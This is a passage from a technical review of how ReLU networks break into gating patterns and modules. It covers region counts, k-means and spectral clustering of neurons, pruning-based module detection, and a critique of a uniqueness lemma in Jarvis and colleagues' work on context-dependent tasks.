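A short, exact description would be easy to find if trained networks used only a few gating patterns. Hanin and Rolnick proposed a reason why their 2019 counts were far below the theoretical maximum. Along a straight line through the input space, a new pattern begins each time a neuron switches on or off. A neuron switches many times only if its pre-activation keeps crossing zero, which requires either very large swings or a bias set at just the right level. Neither is likely in a newly initialised network, and both seem hard to learn by gradient descent. Each neuron therefore adds only a few patterns along the line. By a similar argument, a network with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs should have roughly $n^d/d!$ patterns if $n$ is much larger than $d$.

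They also tried to increase the number of patterns by training a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The formula predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ patterns for a network of that size. The number of patterns rose as the network memorised more points, but only by a small factor. With the largest set of points, the network essentially failed to learn, and the number no longer followed this trend.

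Qi, Wei and colleagues examined that failure in detail in *Expressivity Saturation* (June 2026). They again trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random labels for random points in a plane, and made the task harder by adding points. To count regions exactly, they started in one region, worked out its boundaries, crossed each boundary to find the neighbouring regions, and continued until they had found every region that overlapped a fixed square. The counts below are averages over five training runs.

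| Training points | Regions before training | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The starting counts are lower than Hanin and Rolnick's 4,608 at least partly because that figure is for the whole plane, not just a square.

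The number of regions after training rises and then falls as the task gets harder. With 500 points, training increases it from 1,152 to 4,229. With 10,000 points, training reduces it to 41, but the network also fails to form a useful boundary between the classes. Having fewer patterns makes a network easier to describe, but a low count is evidence of a simple solution only if the network also performs the task well.

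The size of the fall depends on the training method and the setting. For 5,000 points, Qi and colleagues report 452 regions after 10,000 epochs with their usual optimiser, Adam, and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent. They count both as collapsed, although 962 is only about 16% below the starting figure. With three inputs instead of two, a network of the same size began with about 12,660 regions. After 100 epochs, it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. The second result is a clear decline but much smaller than the fall to 41, though these runs were also much shorter.

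Random labels are an extreme case because there is no rule to learn. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted regions in networks that had learned the very simple task of telling apart three clusters of points. Their networks had one to four hidden layers. The table covers those with 16 neurons in each layer and gives $n^d/d!$ next to each count.

| Hidden neurons | Regions, 4 inputs | $n^4/4!$ | Regions, 5 inputs | $n^5/5!$ |
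|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 6,885 | 8,738 |
| 32 | 42,243 | 43,691 | 269,000 | 280,000 |
| 48 | 223,000 | 221,000 | 1.78 million | 2.12 million |
| 64 | 624,000 | 699,000 | 5.03 million | 8.95 million |

The formula does not depend on the task or on training, yet most of the counts are close to the value it gives. A network with 64 neurons has millions of gating patterns even when it only has to separate three clusters. The number of patterns evidently depends more on the size of the network and the number of inputs than on what the network has learned.

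Exact region counts are available only for small networks. Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions for a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs that they had trained on California house prices. They did the same for part of an image classifier. Faster computers would provide limited help, because Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions is computationally hard even for shallow networks.

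### What the counts mean for a short description

These counts rule out a short description that is exact for every possible input. A network with $k$ types of neuron can have at most $2^k$ patterns, so the network with 4,229 regions would need at least 13 types, and the one with 5.03 million would need at least 23. The real numbers are probably much higher, because these minimums assume that every combination of types occurs.

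A description that covers only the dataset can be much shorter. A gating matrix cannot have more distinct columns than the dataset has examples, so the 200-point network uses at most 200 of its 2,436 patterns on its training data. Gaines and Bi checked which regions contained any of 10,000 randomly chosen training examples. In the house-price network, at most one in 800 of the regions they had found did. The rest have no effect on the network for those examples, though they could matter for new inputs.

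Even so, a large dataset can produce a very long list of patterns. Sudjianto and colleagues found regions that contain a single example, and a network in which most regions are like this has almost as many patterns as examples. Counting distinct patterns does not show whether they differ in one neuron or in half of them. This difference is crucial for a short description, because if many patterns are nearly the same, a few groups of neurons might reproduce the network's outputs with little error.

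Göring and colleagues recorded the signs of the neurons in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, then gave each test image the most common label among the training images with the most similar signs. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, this was about as accurate as using the whole network. This suggests that images of the same class tend to have similar patterns, even if few are identical. It does not show that the neurons fall into a small number of groups, which a description in terms of a few pathways requires.

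## Finding modules by clustering neurons

To find out whether a network's neurons fall into a few groups, researchers have to compare the neurons' on/off records. Jarvis and colleagues collect these records, group them with k-means, and use the average record of each group as the gates of one pathway. They call the procedure preliminary, and their theory does not depend on it. They tried it on a network whose gates they had already worked out by other means, so they could check the results against known gates.

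### The k-means procedure

The test network has one hidden ReLU layer. Its input specifies one of eight objects and one of three contexts, which makes 24 combinations, and it has to output the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network by gradient descent from very small random weights.
2. Every 100 epochs, run all 24 inputs through it and record the output of every hidden neuron.
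3. Replace each positive output with a 1 and leave the zeros as they are. This gives a gating matrix for that moment in training.
4. Add its rows to the bottom of one long table. Repeat the training run several times from new random weights, adding rows to the same table.
5. Run k-means on the rows, with the number of groups, k, fixed in advance.
6. Treat each centroid as the gating pattern of one type of neuron, and build a gated linear network with one pathway per centroid.

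For example, ten runs of a network with 100 hidden neurons, sampled 80 times each, would produce 80,000 rows of 24 entries. K-means treats every row as a separate neuron, although each neuron accounts for 80 rows.

Sampling during training helps because some patterns are easier to see at certain stages. For instance, the group of always-on neurons emerges early. Sampling also gives more weight to gates that settle quickly. A neuron that keeps the same gates throughout a run adds the same row 80 times, while a pattern that lasts 200 epochs adds only about two rows.

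Pooling neurons from several training runs makes it less likely that the groups depend on one particular set of starting weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, or with one neuron split into two that have the same gates. These differences don't matter for k-means, because it ignores the order of the rows and puts neurons with the same gates in the same group.

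Reducing activity to 1s and 0s discards how strongly each neuron responds. This has some support, since Göring and colleagues found that image classifiers work much better with random sizes than with wrong signs. But it also means that a neuron with almost no effect on the output counts as much as one the network depends on.

### Choosing the number of groups

Jarvis and colleagues ran the clustering with k = 2, 3 and 4. Each time, one centroid was on in all three contexts. With two groups, the other centroid was on in contexts 2 and 3 and off in context 1. With three groups, the always-on centroid was weaker in context 2, because its group also included neurons that are on only in contexts 1 and 3. With four groups, k-means recovered exactly the gates they expected: one that is always on, and one for each pair of contexts that is on only in that pair.

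The six-neuron gating matrix from the start of the report shows where the weaker entries come from. It has two inputs per context. Neurons 1 and 2 are always on, neurons 3 and 6 are on in contexts A and B, neuron 4 is on in A and C, and neuron 5 is on in B and C.

Suppose k = 3 and the starting centroids are the rows of neurons 1, 3 and 5. Neurons 2 and 6 join the neurons whose rows match theirs. Neuron 4's row matches none of the centroids, so k-means assigns it to the nearest one. The squared distance between two rows of 1s and 0s is the number of inputs on which they differ. Neuron 4 differs from neuron 1 on two inputs and from neurons 3 and 5 on four each, so it joins the always-on group. That group's new centroid, the average of its rows, is 1 in contexts A and C and (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67 in context B. No neuron is now closer to a different centroid, so the algorithm stops.

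The squared error for each B input is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(0-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

which makes 4/3 for the two of them. All the other entries match their centroids exactly. The table gives the best grouping for each k.

| k | Groups of neurons | Centroid entries in A, B, C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 0.83, 0.83, 0.67 | 6 |
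| 2 | {1, 2, 4, 5} | 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 3 |
| | {3, 6} | 1, 1, 0 | |
| 3 | {1, 2, 4} | 1, 0.67, 1 | 4/3 |
| | {3, 6} | 1, 1, 0 | |
| | {5} | 0, 1, 1 | |
| 4 | {1, 2} | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| | {3, 6} | 1, 1, 0 | |
| | {4} | 1, 0, 1 | |
| | {5} | 0, 1, 1 | |

The blur at k = 3 is in the middle context, as in the real network. However, putting neuron 5 with the always-on neurons instead of neuron 4 would give the same error and move the blur to context A. The starting centroids determine which grouping k-means finds, so it is worth running it from several starting points.

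A centroid entry of 0.67 is an average, not the gate of any single neuron. If a centroid's entries are fractional across a whole context, the group probably mixes two types of neuron, and a larger k should separate them. Fractions can also appear when a neuron's gates changed during training and its early and late rows ended up in the same group. A researcher could distinguish these cases by checking when the conflicting rows were recorded.

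Neurons close to their thresholds are another source of fractions. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that activation patterns may "flicker" when the weights change slightly, which makes statistics based on them unstable. Adding more groups would not help, because k-means would only be clustering noise.

The k-means error alone cannot determine k, because the lowest possible error never rises as k increases, and in a noisy matrix it would keep falling until nearly every row had its own group. Jarvis and colleagues therefore build a gated copy of the ReLU network for each k and measure the mean squared error between the copy's outputs and the original's. The elbow in this error was at four groups, and adding more brought little improvement.

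A wrong gate adds to this error only if it changes the network's outputs. If neuron 4 had tiny weights, for example, merging it with the always-on neurons would barely change the outputs. Three patterns would then be enough, although the k-means error would still be 4/3.

### Limits of the k-means test

The analyst has to decide where the elbow is, and a less tidy network's curve might not have an obvious one. The test also requires a new gated network for every value of k. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used k-means to group inputs instead of neurons. They supplied the true number of clusters, which they knew because they had generated the data.

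*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) groups neurons without choosing the number of groups, k, in advance. It links two neurons if their activations are more similar than would be likely for independent neurons, then treats each connected set as a group. The significance threshold determines the number of groups. But the method leaves out neurons whose activity never varies, so in a gating matrix it would exclude every always-on neuron and therefore miss one of the four modules in the test task.

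Checking the groups on new inputs would also catch those that exist only because of the particular inputs in the dataset. *FlowGenesis* (2026) describes a version of this check for a different kind of network. It groups neurons by their correlations on 500 test examples and uses another 500 to see whether the groups reappear. The same check would work on a gating matrix with enough columns.

The procedure also assumes that each type of neuron keeps the same gates throughout training, because a centroid has one fixed entry per input. This was true of the one-layer networks that Jarvis and colleagues studied, but gated linear networks in general can change their gates. Sampling can also end too early. In their two-layer network, the always-on pathway took shape at around epoch 500 and the others only at around epoch 12,000, so samples from the first 10,000 epochs could miss most of the modules.

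Every input also adds a dimension to the clustering. Using all 60,000 MNIST training images would lengthen each row from 24 entries to 60,000. The mix of inputs affects the result too, because k-means weights every column equally. Suppose the six-neuron matrix had 100 inputs each from A and C but only one from B. Merging neuron 4 with the always-on neurons would then add 0.67 to the squared error that k-means minimizes, while merging neuron 5 with them would add about 67. K-means will therefore tend to merge neurons that differ only in the rarest context, however important that context is to the task.

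The test was easy because it covered a single small task. Jarvis and colleagues argue that a one-layer network trained on this task can use only two kinds of gate, those that depend on the context alone and those that open for a single input. With three contexts, a neuron that is on in at least one of them can have only seven on-off patterns across them. A network trained on photographs could have far more types of neuron, with much less distinct boundaries between them. Even well-separated groups would show only that different neurons are active at different times. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) distinguishes this from having separable machinery, which it tests for by ablation.

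### Grouping neurons by their weights

Researchers clustered neurons by their weights before anyone clustered them by their gates in this way. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) treats a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. A module here is a set of neurons with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest. This definition uses no inputs, so the choice of dataset cannot distort the grouping.

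They score a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links between group $i$ and the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link strengths at each neuron in the group. Each term is the share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, so dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share. A lower value means a more modular network.

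Finding the best division exactly is impractical, so the paper uses spectral clustering. This method gives each neuron a position in a k-dimensional space using eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Strongly linked neurons tend to be close together in this space. The method then groups the neurons by running k-means on their positions. The main experiments use k = 12.

A network can have a low n-cut just because its weights are uneven. To rule this out, Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. The table shows some of their results, with the n-cut converted to the average share of link strength that leaves a group. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, pruning here removes 90% of the weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero. VGG is a larger convolutional image classifier.

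| Network and training | Share leaving the group | Share after shuffling | Runs that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST, dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST, L1 penalty and pruning | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 85.6% | 83.9% | 0 of 5 |
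| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

Plain feedforward networks were reliably more modular than their shuffled copies, as long as they had no L1 or L2 penalty on the weights. Their groups were still far from self-contained, since about 70% of the link strength led out of the group even with dropout and pruning. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST were more modular than their shuffles only with an L2 penalty and no pruning. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes only slightly. In ResNet-50, 34.4% of the link strength led out of the group, compared with 34.9% in the shuffles.

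The number of groups matters for this method too. Filan and colleagues compared each of 40 pruned plain networks with 320 shuffled versions of itself. With two groups, none of the networks beat every shuffle, but 37 did with four groups and nearly all did with seven or ten.

They also examined what makes a network modular. Networks that could not learn a set of random labels were no more modular than shuffled versions of themselves, but networks that memorised a smaller set were. Tasks that allow parallel work also seem to increase modularity. When the input was two digits side by side and the target was the last digit of their sum, networks were more modular than their shuffled versions by a wider margin than when both halves always showed the same digit.

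Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mix of handwritten digits and images of vertical lines. They expected a lower n-cut than for either dataset alone if separate parts of the network had specialised in digits and in lines. Without dropout, however, the n-cut was 8.0, between 7.4 for lines and 8.9 for digits. They caution that the line images are artificial. But a gating matrix would probably reveal specialisation by type of input, so this result is a reason to doubt that clustering by weights will find the same groups.

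A more recent method compares neurons' weights directly instead of looking for strongly linked neurons. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) represents each neuron by its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, groups the neurons with k-means, and replaces each group with a single neuron. In preliminary experiments, both the incoming and outgoing weights were useful for detecting similar neurons. The method finds neurons that could replace one another, which is closer to what Jarvis and colleagues look for than a set of strongly linked neurons from different layers.

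### Pruning the network first

A network can solve a modular task without its modules being obvious from its weights. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on a task with four outputs, two of which depend only on the first two inputs and two only on the remaining inputs. For each input and output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along every path between them and added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the totals were clearly larger where the output depended on the input. In networks with two or three hidden layers, statistical tests could not confirm the difference, even though all the networks solved the task perfectly.

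They solve this by removing as much of the network as possible before looking for groups. They start with whole neurons, scoring each one by roughly how much the error would change if its output were zero. They remove the neurons with the lowest scores, retrain, and repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy. Then they go back one step and continue with smaller cuts. After that they do the same with individual weights, starting with the smallest. Pruning neurons first matters because pruning only weights left the network with more neurons than it needed for a calculation that several outputs shared.

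In the pruned network, each neuron gets a list of 1s and 0s that shows which later neurons it can reach. The list resembles a row of a gating matrix, with later neurons in place of inputs. Patil and colleagues group neurons in the same layer that have similar lists, and choose the number of groups by comparing the distances within groups with those expected by chance. They then join groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

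In 33 of 36 trials on networks that had to classify two handwritten digits at once, the method found two completely separate modules, one for each digit. A harder task required the network to read two digits from 0 to 7, convert them to binary and compute three logical functions of the result. The method usually found a module for each of the three outputs, but it reliably found the modules for the two digits only in deeper networks. It often grouped the neurons in the middle layers into one module.

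Network depth also affected the results on logic tasks. If a network had fewer layers than the task had stages, the method merged the later stages into one module. The method also worked less well when two parts of a task shared many inputs, or when few outputs used a given part.

These modules belong to the pruned network, which has been retrained many times. Patil and colleagues had already shown that ordinary training does not reliably produce such a clear structure. The method therefore gives better evidence about how a task can be divided than about how an ordinary network divides it. Clustering by gates does not change the network, but there may be no clear groups to find.

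### Similar inputs and similar effects

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs activate them or because they affect the network's output in the same way. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity, and tested whether they lead to the same groups. They used 249 networks trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in four ways:

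- **Covariance** (upstream): how strongly the two neurons' activity varies together across inputs.
- **Input sensitivity** (upstream): whether the same small changes to the image affect both neurons.
- **Output sensitivity** (downstream): whether changes in the two neurons have similar effects on the network's final scores.
- **Loss Hessian** (downstream): how much one neuron's effect on the error depends on the activity of the other.

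They used each measure with and without adjusting for the overall size of each neuron's values, which makes eight versions. To find the groups, they maximised a modularity score from network science:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(A_{cc} - a_c^2\right)$$

$A_{cc}$ is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between neurons in group $c$. The second term, $a_c^2$, is the share expected by chance, given the group's total similarity to all neurons. The search determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 neurons.

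The upstream measures usually agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had predicted that all the measures would broadly agree. They repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks to see how much of this pattern came from learning. Most of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, while the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training brought the two families only slightly closer together.

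Dropout raised the modularity score more than any other form of regularisation that Lange and colleagues tried. They had expected it to lower the score by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weights more clusterable. A high score can therefore reflect duplicated neurons rather than a clearer division of work between groups.

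Gating patterns record only which inputs turn a neuron on, not how it affects the output. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the output sensitivity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is the size of $a_i \cdot a_j$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their outgoing weights. The gating matrix doesn't contain these weights, so neurons with identical gates can still affect the output differently.

This isn't necessarily evidence against modules found from gates. A pathway is a whole matrix, which can link several patterns in the inputs to several patterns in the outputs. Its neurons can therefore share a gate while contributing to different outputs, in which case a downstream measure would split the pathway.

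Different upstream measures can also produce different groups. The covariance measure would not recover the groups that k-means finds from the gates in the six-neuron matrix. The gates of neurons 3 and 4 have a correlation of −0.5, because each is on in a context where the other is off. Lange and colleagues ignore the sign, so the pair would have a similarity of 0.5 after their adjustment for size. The always-on neurons would have no covariance with any other neuron. This problem is smaller with real activations, because the strength of an active neuron's response still varies.

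Groups based on connections also correspond only loosely to groups based on activity. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which sparse connections between two modules led each to specialise, but Lange and colleagues point to evidence that even extremely sparse connections do not always separate functions. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes training recurrent networks so that two groups of neurons share little information. The groups' activity became clearly distinct, and their outgoing connections also specialised, with a score of 0.173 compared with 0.021 under ordinary training. However, the spread across networks was 0.151, so some networks had probably specialised very little.

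## Why the modules found serve several contexts at once

In a test network that answers questions in three contexts, Jarvis and colleagues found groups of neurons that are either always on or active in two of the contexts. They found no neurons that serve a single context, although someone designing the network would probably give each context its own module. They argue that training produces the shared groups because these groups reduce the error fastest.

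### The task and its four modules

Each of the eight objects and three contexts has its own input. On every example, the inputs for the current object and context are 1 and the other nine are 0.

The outputs form four blocks. One block lists the properties an object has in every context, arranged in a hierarchy like the canary, salmon, oak and rose example. Each of the other three lists the object's properties in one context and must be zero in the other two. No linear network can do this, because it can only add the effect of the object to the effect of the context, and here the context has to switch the object's effect on and off.

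Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 700 hidden neurons from very small starting weights, with no penalty or other incentive for neurons to specialise by context. They then built a gated linear copy with four pathways of 100 neurons each. The common pathway is always on. It receives the object and the context, and learns as much of the task as a linear network can. The other three pathways receive only the object, and each is on in two contexts. Together they learn the rest of the task. All four pathways connect to every output.

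The copy's loss curve closely followed the ReLU network's, and the two networks' outputs, sampled during training, agreed. Their hidden layers also placed the 24 inputs in nearly the same positions relative to one another. An alternative copy, with a common pathway and one pathway per context, did not follow the ReLU network's loss curve.

Jarvis and colleagues call this pattern structured mixed selectivity. The neurons respond in several contexts, as mixed-selective neurons do, but only in a few regular combinations.

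### Errors that cancel

None of the four pathways gives correct answers by itself. A small calculation shows how they combine. Call the contexts A, B and C, and suppose that four of the eight objects can move and that every context's block includes this property. The input is the canary in context A, so the property should be 1 in block A and 0 in the other two. If the common pathway learns first, the pathways end up contributing these amounts:

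| | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pathway | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| AB pathway | 1/6 | 1/6 | −2/6 |
| AC pathway | 1/6 | −2/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The BC pathway is off. The common pathway gets two-thirds of the way to the right answer in block A but produces a small error in each of the other blocks. The AB pathway completes part of block A and makes the error in block B worse. The AC pathway then cancels both errors in block B, and the AB pathway does the same in block C.

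The AB pathway's largest output is therefore a negative number in the block for context C, even though the pathway is never on in that context. This output removes errors that the other pathways produce in contexts A and B. A researcher who examined the AB pathway alone might instead conclude that it mainly suppresses movement in context C. The pathway is a real part of the computation, but its role makes sense only when it is examined together with the others.

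The final outputs don't show which contexts a pathway is on in. Once the common pathway has learned all it can, the leftover error for each object averages to zero across the three contexts, because otherwise the pathway could reduce the error further by adjusting that object's weights. The errors left in A and B therefore sum to the exact negative of the error left in C. A copy of the network with one pathway per context could compute the same answers by using the AB pathway's weights with the signs reversed for context C. To distinguish the two networks, we have to look at their gates and the course of training.

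### The argument that this description is unique

Jarvis and colleagues have a five-step argument for their claim that only this set of gates fits the ReLU network's loss curve. They add that no other set a ReLU network can produce learns faster. The steps are:

1. Lemma 4.1 limits a one-layer network to gates that depend on the context alone or open for a single example.
2. A version of the Cauchy interlacing theorem shows that deleting a row or column from a matrix cannot increase its largest singular value. A pathway that ignores some inputs or outputs therefore cannot learn its strongest mode any faster.
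3. The common pathway's inputs and outputs are never negative, so removing examples from its effective dataset can only weaken its correlations. The fastest version is on for every example.
4. Once the common pathway has finished, the context inputs have no remaining correlation with the error. A pathway for a single example would have to learn from one object input, which is equivalent to deleting the others, and the interlacing theorem shows that this cannot help.
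5. This leaves pathways that are on in one context and pathways that are on in two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both, and the two-context version learned faster. When they trained all six context pathways together with the common one, the single-context pathways stayed inactive.

The interlacing result is sound, but it concerns only the largest singular value, and the last step is an experiment on one dataset. The first step has a more serious problem.

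### A gap in the lemma

The proof of Lemma 4.1 uses a smaller task with two objects and two contexts, which gives four examples. Suppose a neuron has weights $a$ and $b$ for the objects and $c$ and $d$ for the contexts. Jarvis and colleagues consider a neuron that is on for object 2 in context 1 and object 1 in context 2, and off for the other two examples. It would need

$$b + c > 0, \quad a + d > 0, \quad a + c \le 0, \quad b + d \le 0$$

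The first two conditions require $a+b+c+d$ to be positive, and the last two require it to be zero or negative, so no such neuron can exist. The paper concludes that no gate can depend on the combination of object and context.

That conclusion does not follow, because this exclusive-or pattern is only one way to combine them. The weights (1, 0, 0.5, −0.5) give a counterexample:

| Example | Input | Pre-activation | Gate |
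|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1, context 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 |
| Object 2, context 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Object 1, context 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Object 2, context 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

This neuron is on for both objects in context 1 but for only one in context 2, so its gate does not depend on the context alone, and it is on for three examples rather than one. A ReLU neuron can produce 14 of the 16 possible on/off patterns for four examples, all but exclusive-or and its reverse. The lemma allows only eight of those 14. Of the six it excludes, two depend on the object alone and four, including this one, are on for three of the four examples.

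Jarvis and colleagues argue separately against gates that depend only on the object, on the grounds that neurons with such gates cannot make the output depend on the context in the right way. This is true of a network made up entirely of these neurons, but a network could still include some of them alongside others.

The gap is much wider in the full task. A neuron's pre-activation is its weight for the object plus its weight for the context. If the three contexts are ranked by weight, each object turns the neuron on in the top one, two or three contexts, or in none. Counting the distinct records this allows for eight objects gives

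$$6 \cdot 4^8 - 6 \cdot 3^8 + 2^8 = 354{,}106$$

The lemma allows 32 of them: eight that depend on the context alone and 24 that open for one example.

Under a looser reading of the lemma, several single-example pathways could replace one neuron. They could reproduce the neuron's outputs at any given moment, but each would have its own weights and learn separately. Any gating pattern could be built this way, including exclusive-or, so the lemma would no longer rule out any pattern.

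Since the search in the last step covers only the gates that the lemma permits, Jarvis and colleagues have not proved that their description is unique or that it is the fastest. The description may still be right. Neither the agreement in loss and outputs nor the clustering results depend on the lemma. If neurons with other gates played a large part, adding a fifth group should have improved the gated copy noticeably, but it did not. One could easily check how many trained neurons have gates that the lemma excludes, and how much those neurons contribute to the output.

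### Where the speed advantage comes from

Singular values alone could not settle the choice between one-context and two-context pathways, so a simulation was needed. After the common pathway has finished, the remaining error in contexts A and B is the negative of the error in C, so a pathway that is on in A and B has the same singular values as one that is on only in C. If all the contexts have the same structure and the pathways start at the same size, the race reduction predicts identical growth curves.

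The two-context pathways must therefore gain their lead earlier, while the common pathway is still learning. Suppose a distinction between objects, such as animals versus plants, is equally strong in all four output blocks. For a pathway that is on in one context, the distinction counts once in the shared block and once in that context's block, so the pathway's correlation has a relative strength of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.4$. For a pathway that is on in two contexts, it counts twice in the shared block and once in each of those contexts' blocks, which gives $\sqrt{2^2+1^2+1^2} \approx 2.4$. The common pathway's strength is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} \approx 3.5$.

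The common pathway learns first, but the two-context pathways initially grow about 1.7 times as fast as the single-context ones. Growth from small weights is roughly exponential, so the two-context pathways can be much stronger than the single-context ones by the time the common pathway finishes learning. Jarvis and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it fits their finding that single-context pathways stay inactive when all six compete. The calculation also suggests that the two-context modules depend partly on the shared output block, which favors neurons that are on in more contexts.

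### More contexts and more layers

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the experiment with three, four and five contexts, using the same hierarchy of properties in each. In every case, the gated copy that matched the ReLU network had a common pathway and one further pathway per context, which was on in every context except that one. Each further pathway therefore serves $C-1$ of the $C$ contexts, or 67% of them with three contexts, 75% with four and 80% with five.

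Because the contexts have the same structure, all the context pathways grow at the same rate. The size $B$ of a mode follows

$$\tau \frac{dB}{dt} = 2B\left(S - \frac{BD}{C-1}\right)$$

where $S$ is its singular value and $D$ its input variance. (The paper's appendix gives the overlap between two pathways' output patterns as −1/6 for four contexts and −1/12 for five. The correct values are −1/3 and −1/4, which lead to the equation above.) A pathway alone would stop at $S/D$, but here each one grows to $(C-1)$ times that size. The pathways partly cancel one another, so each has to produce more than it would alone. With more contexts, it becomes harder to interpret a pathway in isolation.

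The equation matched the simulations closely, but the attempted proof covers only three contexts. With four contexts, a pathway could also be on in two of them. After the common pathway has finished, such a pathway's correlations would be about 15% stronger than those of a pathway on in three, but it would start weaker, with a relative strength of 2.4 compared with 3.5. The match in the loss curves suggests that the early lead decides the outcome, although Jarvis and colleagues report no gated network with pathways of this kind.

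With two contexts, $C-1$ is one, so each pathway should serve a single context. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks to classify objects by three binary features, using different rules in each of two contexts. When every feature and context had its own input dimension, the hidden neurons formed groups of this kind, active in one context and nearly silent in the other. When the inputs mixed all the variables, these groups disappeared.

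Johnston and Fusi also use learning speed to explain their result. They split the inputs into a part with separate variables and a part with mixed ones, and trained a network on each part alone. As they made the mixed part stronger, the single-context groups began to fade at about the point where the network trained on that part started to learn faster.

Some networks with mixed inputs had a subtler kind of module. When they learned enough tasks, their activity in the two contexts lay along separate directions, although the same neurons were active in both. Clustering a gating matrix would miss these modules because no group of neurons switches on and off with the context. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) also reports that modular networks quickly learn related tasks, while non-modular networks quickly learn unrelated ones.

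Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, share parts between tasks in a similar way. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) describes networks in which every task that required remembering a position on a circle used the same pattern of activity. When the neurons could have only positive outputs, particular clusters of neurons produced these shared patterns.

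When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer to the network for the contextual task, they found that every neuron in the first layer was always on, while the second layer had the same common and two-context groups as before. They regard this as a sign of a strong preference for sharing, because two layers of gates can combine objects and contexts in ways that one layer cannot. However, an always-on first layer is just a linear map. The second layer's pre-activations are therefore still a sum of an object term and a context term, so its neurons have no more possible gates than those of a one-layer network. This makes the second layer's groups less informative than the fact that the first layer stayed linear.

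Unlike the one-layer networks, the two-layer networks varied across their 100 runs, because the weights aligned at different times. The ReLU network and its gated copy varied by similar amounts, and their most typical runs had nearly the same loss curve. Samples of their outputs also agreed at the plateaus between drops in the loss. However, not every run learned the exact optimal features, so typical runs match but not every pair of runs does.

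Deeper networks can organise contexts differently from layer to layer, so modules found in one layer may not describe the whole network. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) reports that convolutional networks with structured representations had a grid-like arrangement in the early layers, separate directions for the two tasks in the middle layers, and parallel directions near the output.

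### When variables get separate neurons

Other researchers have asked when mixed selectivity is the most efficient arrangement, rather than the fastest to learn. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied linear networks that must reproduce several variables from non-negative hidden activity while keeping both that activity and their weights small. They call a network modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

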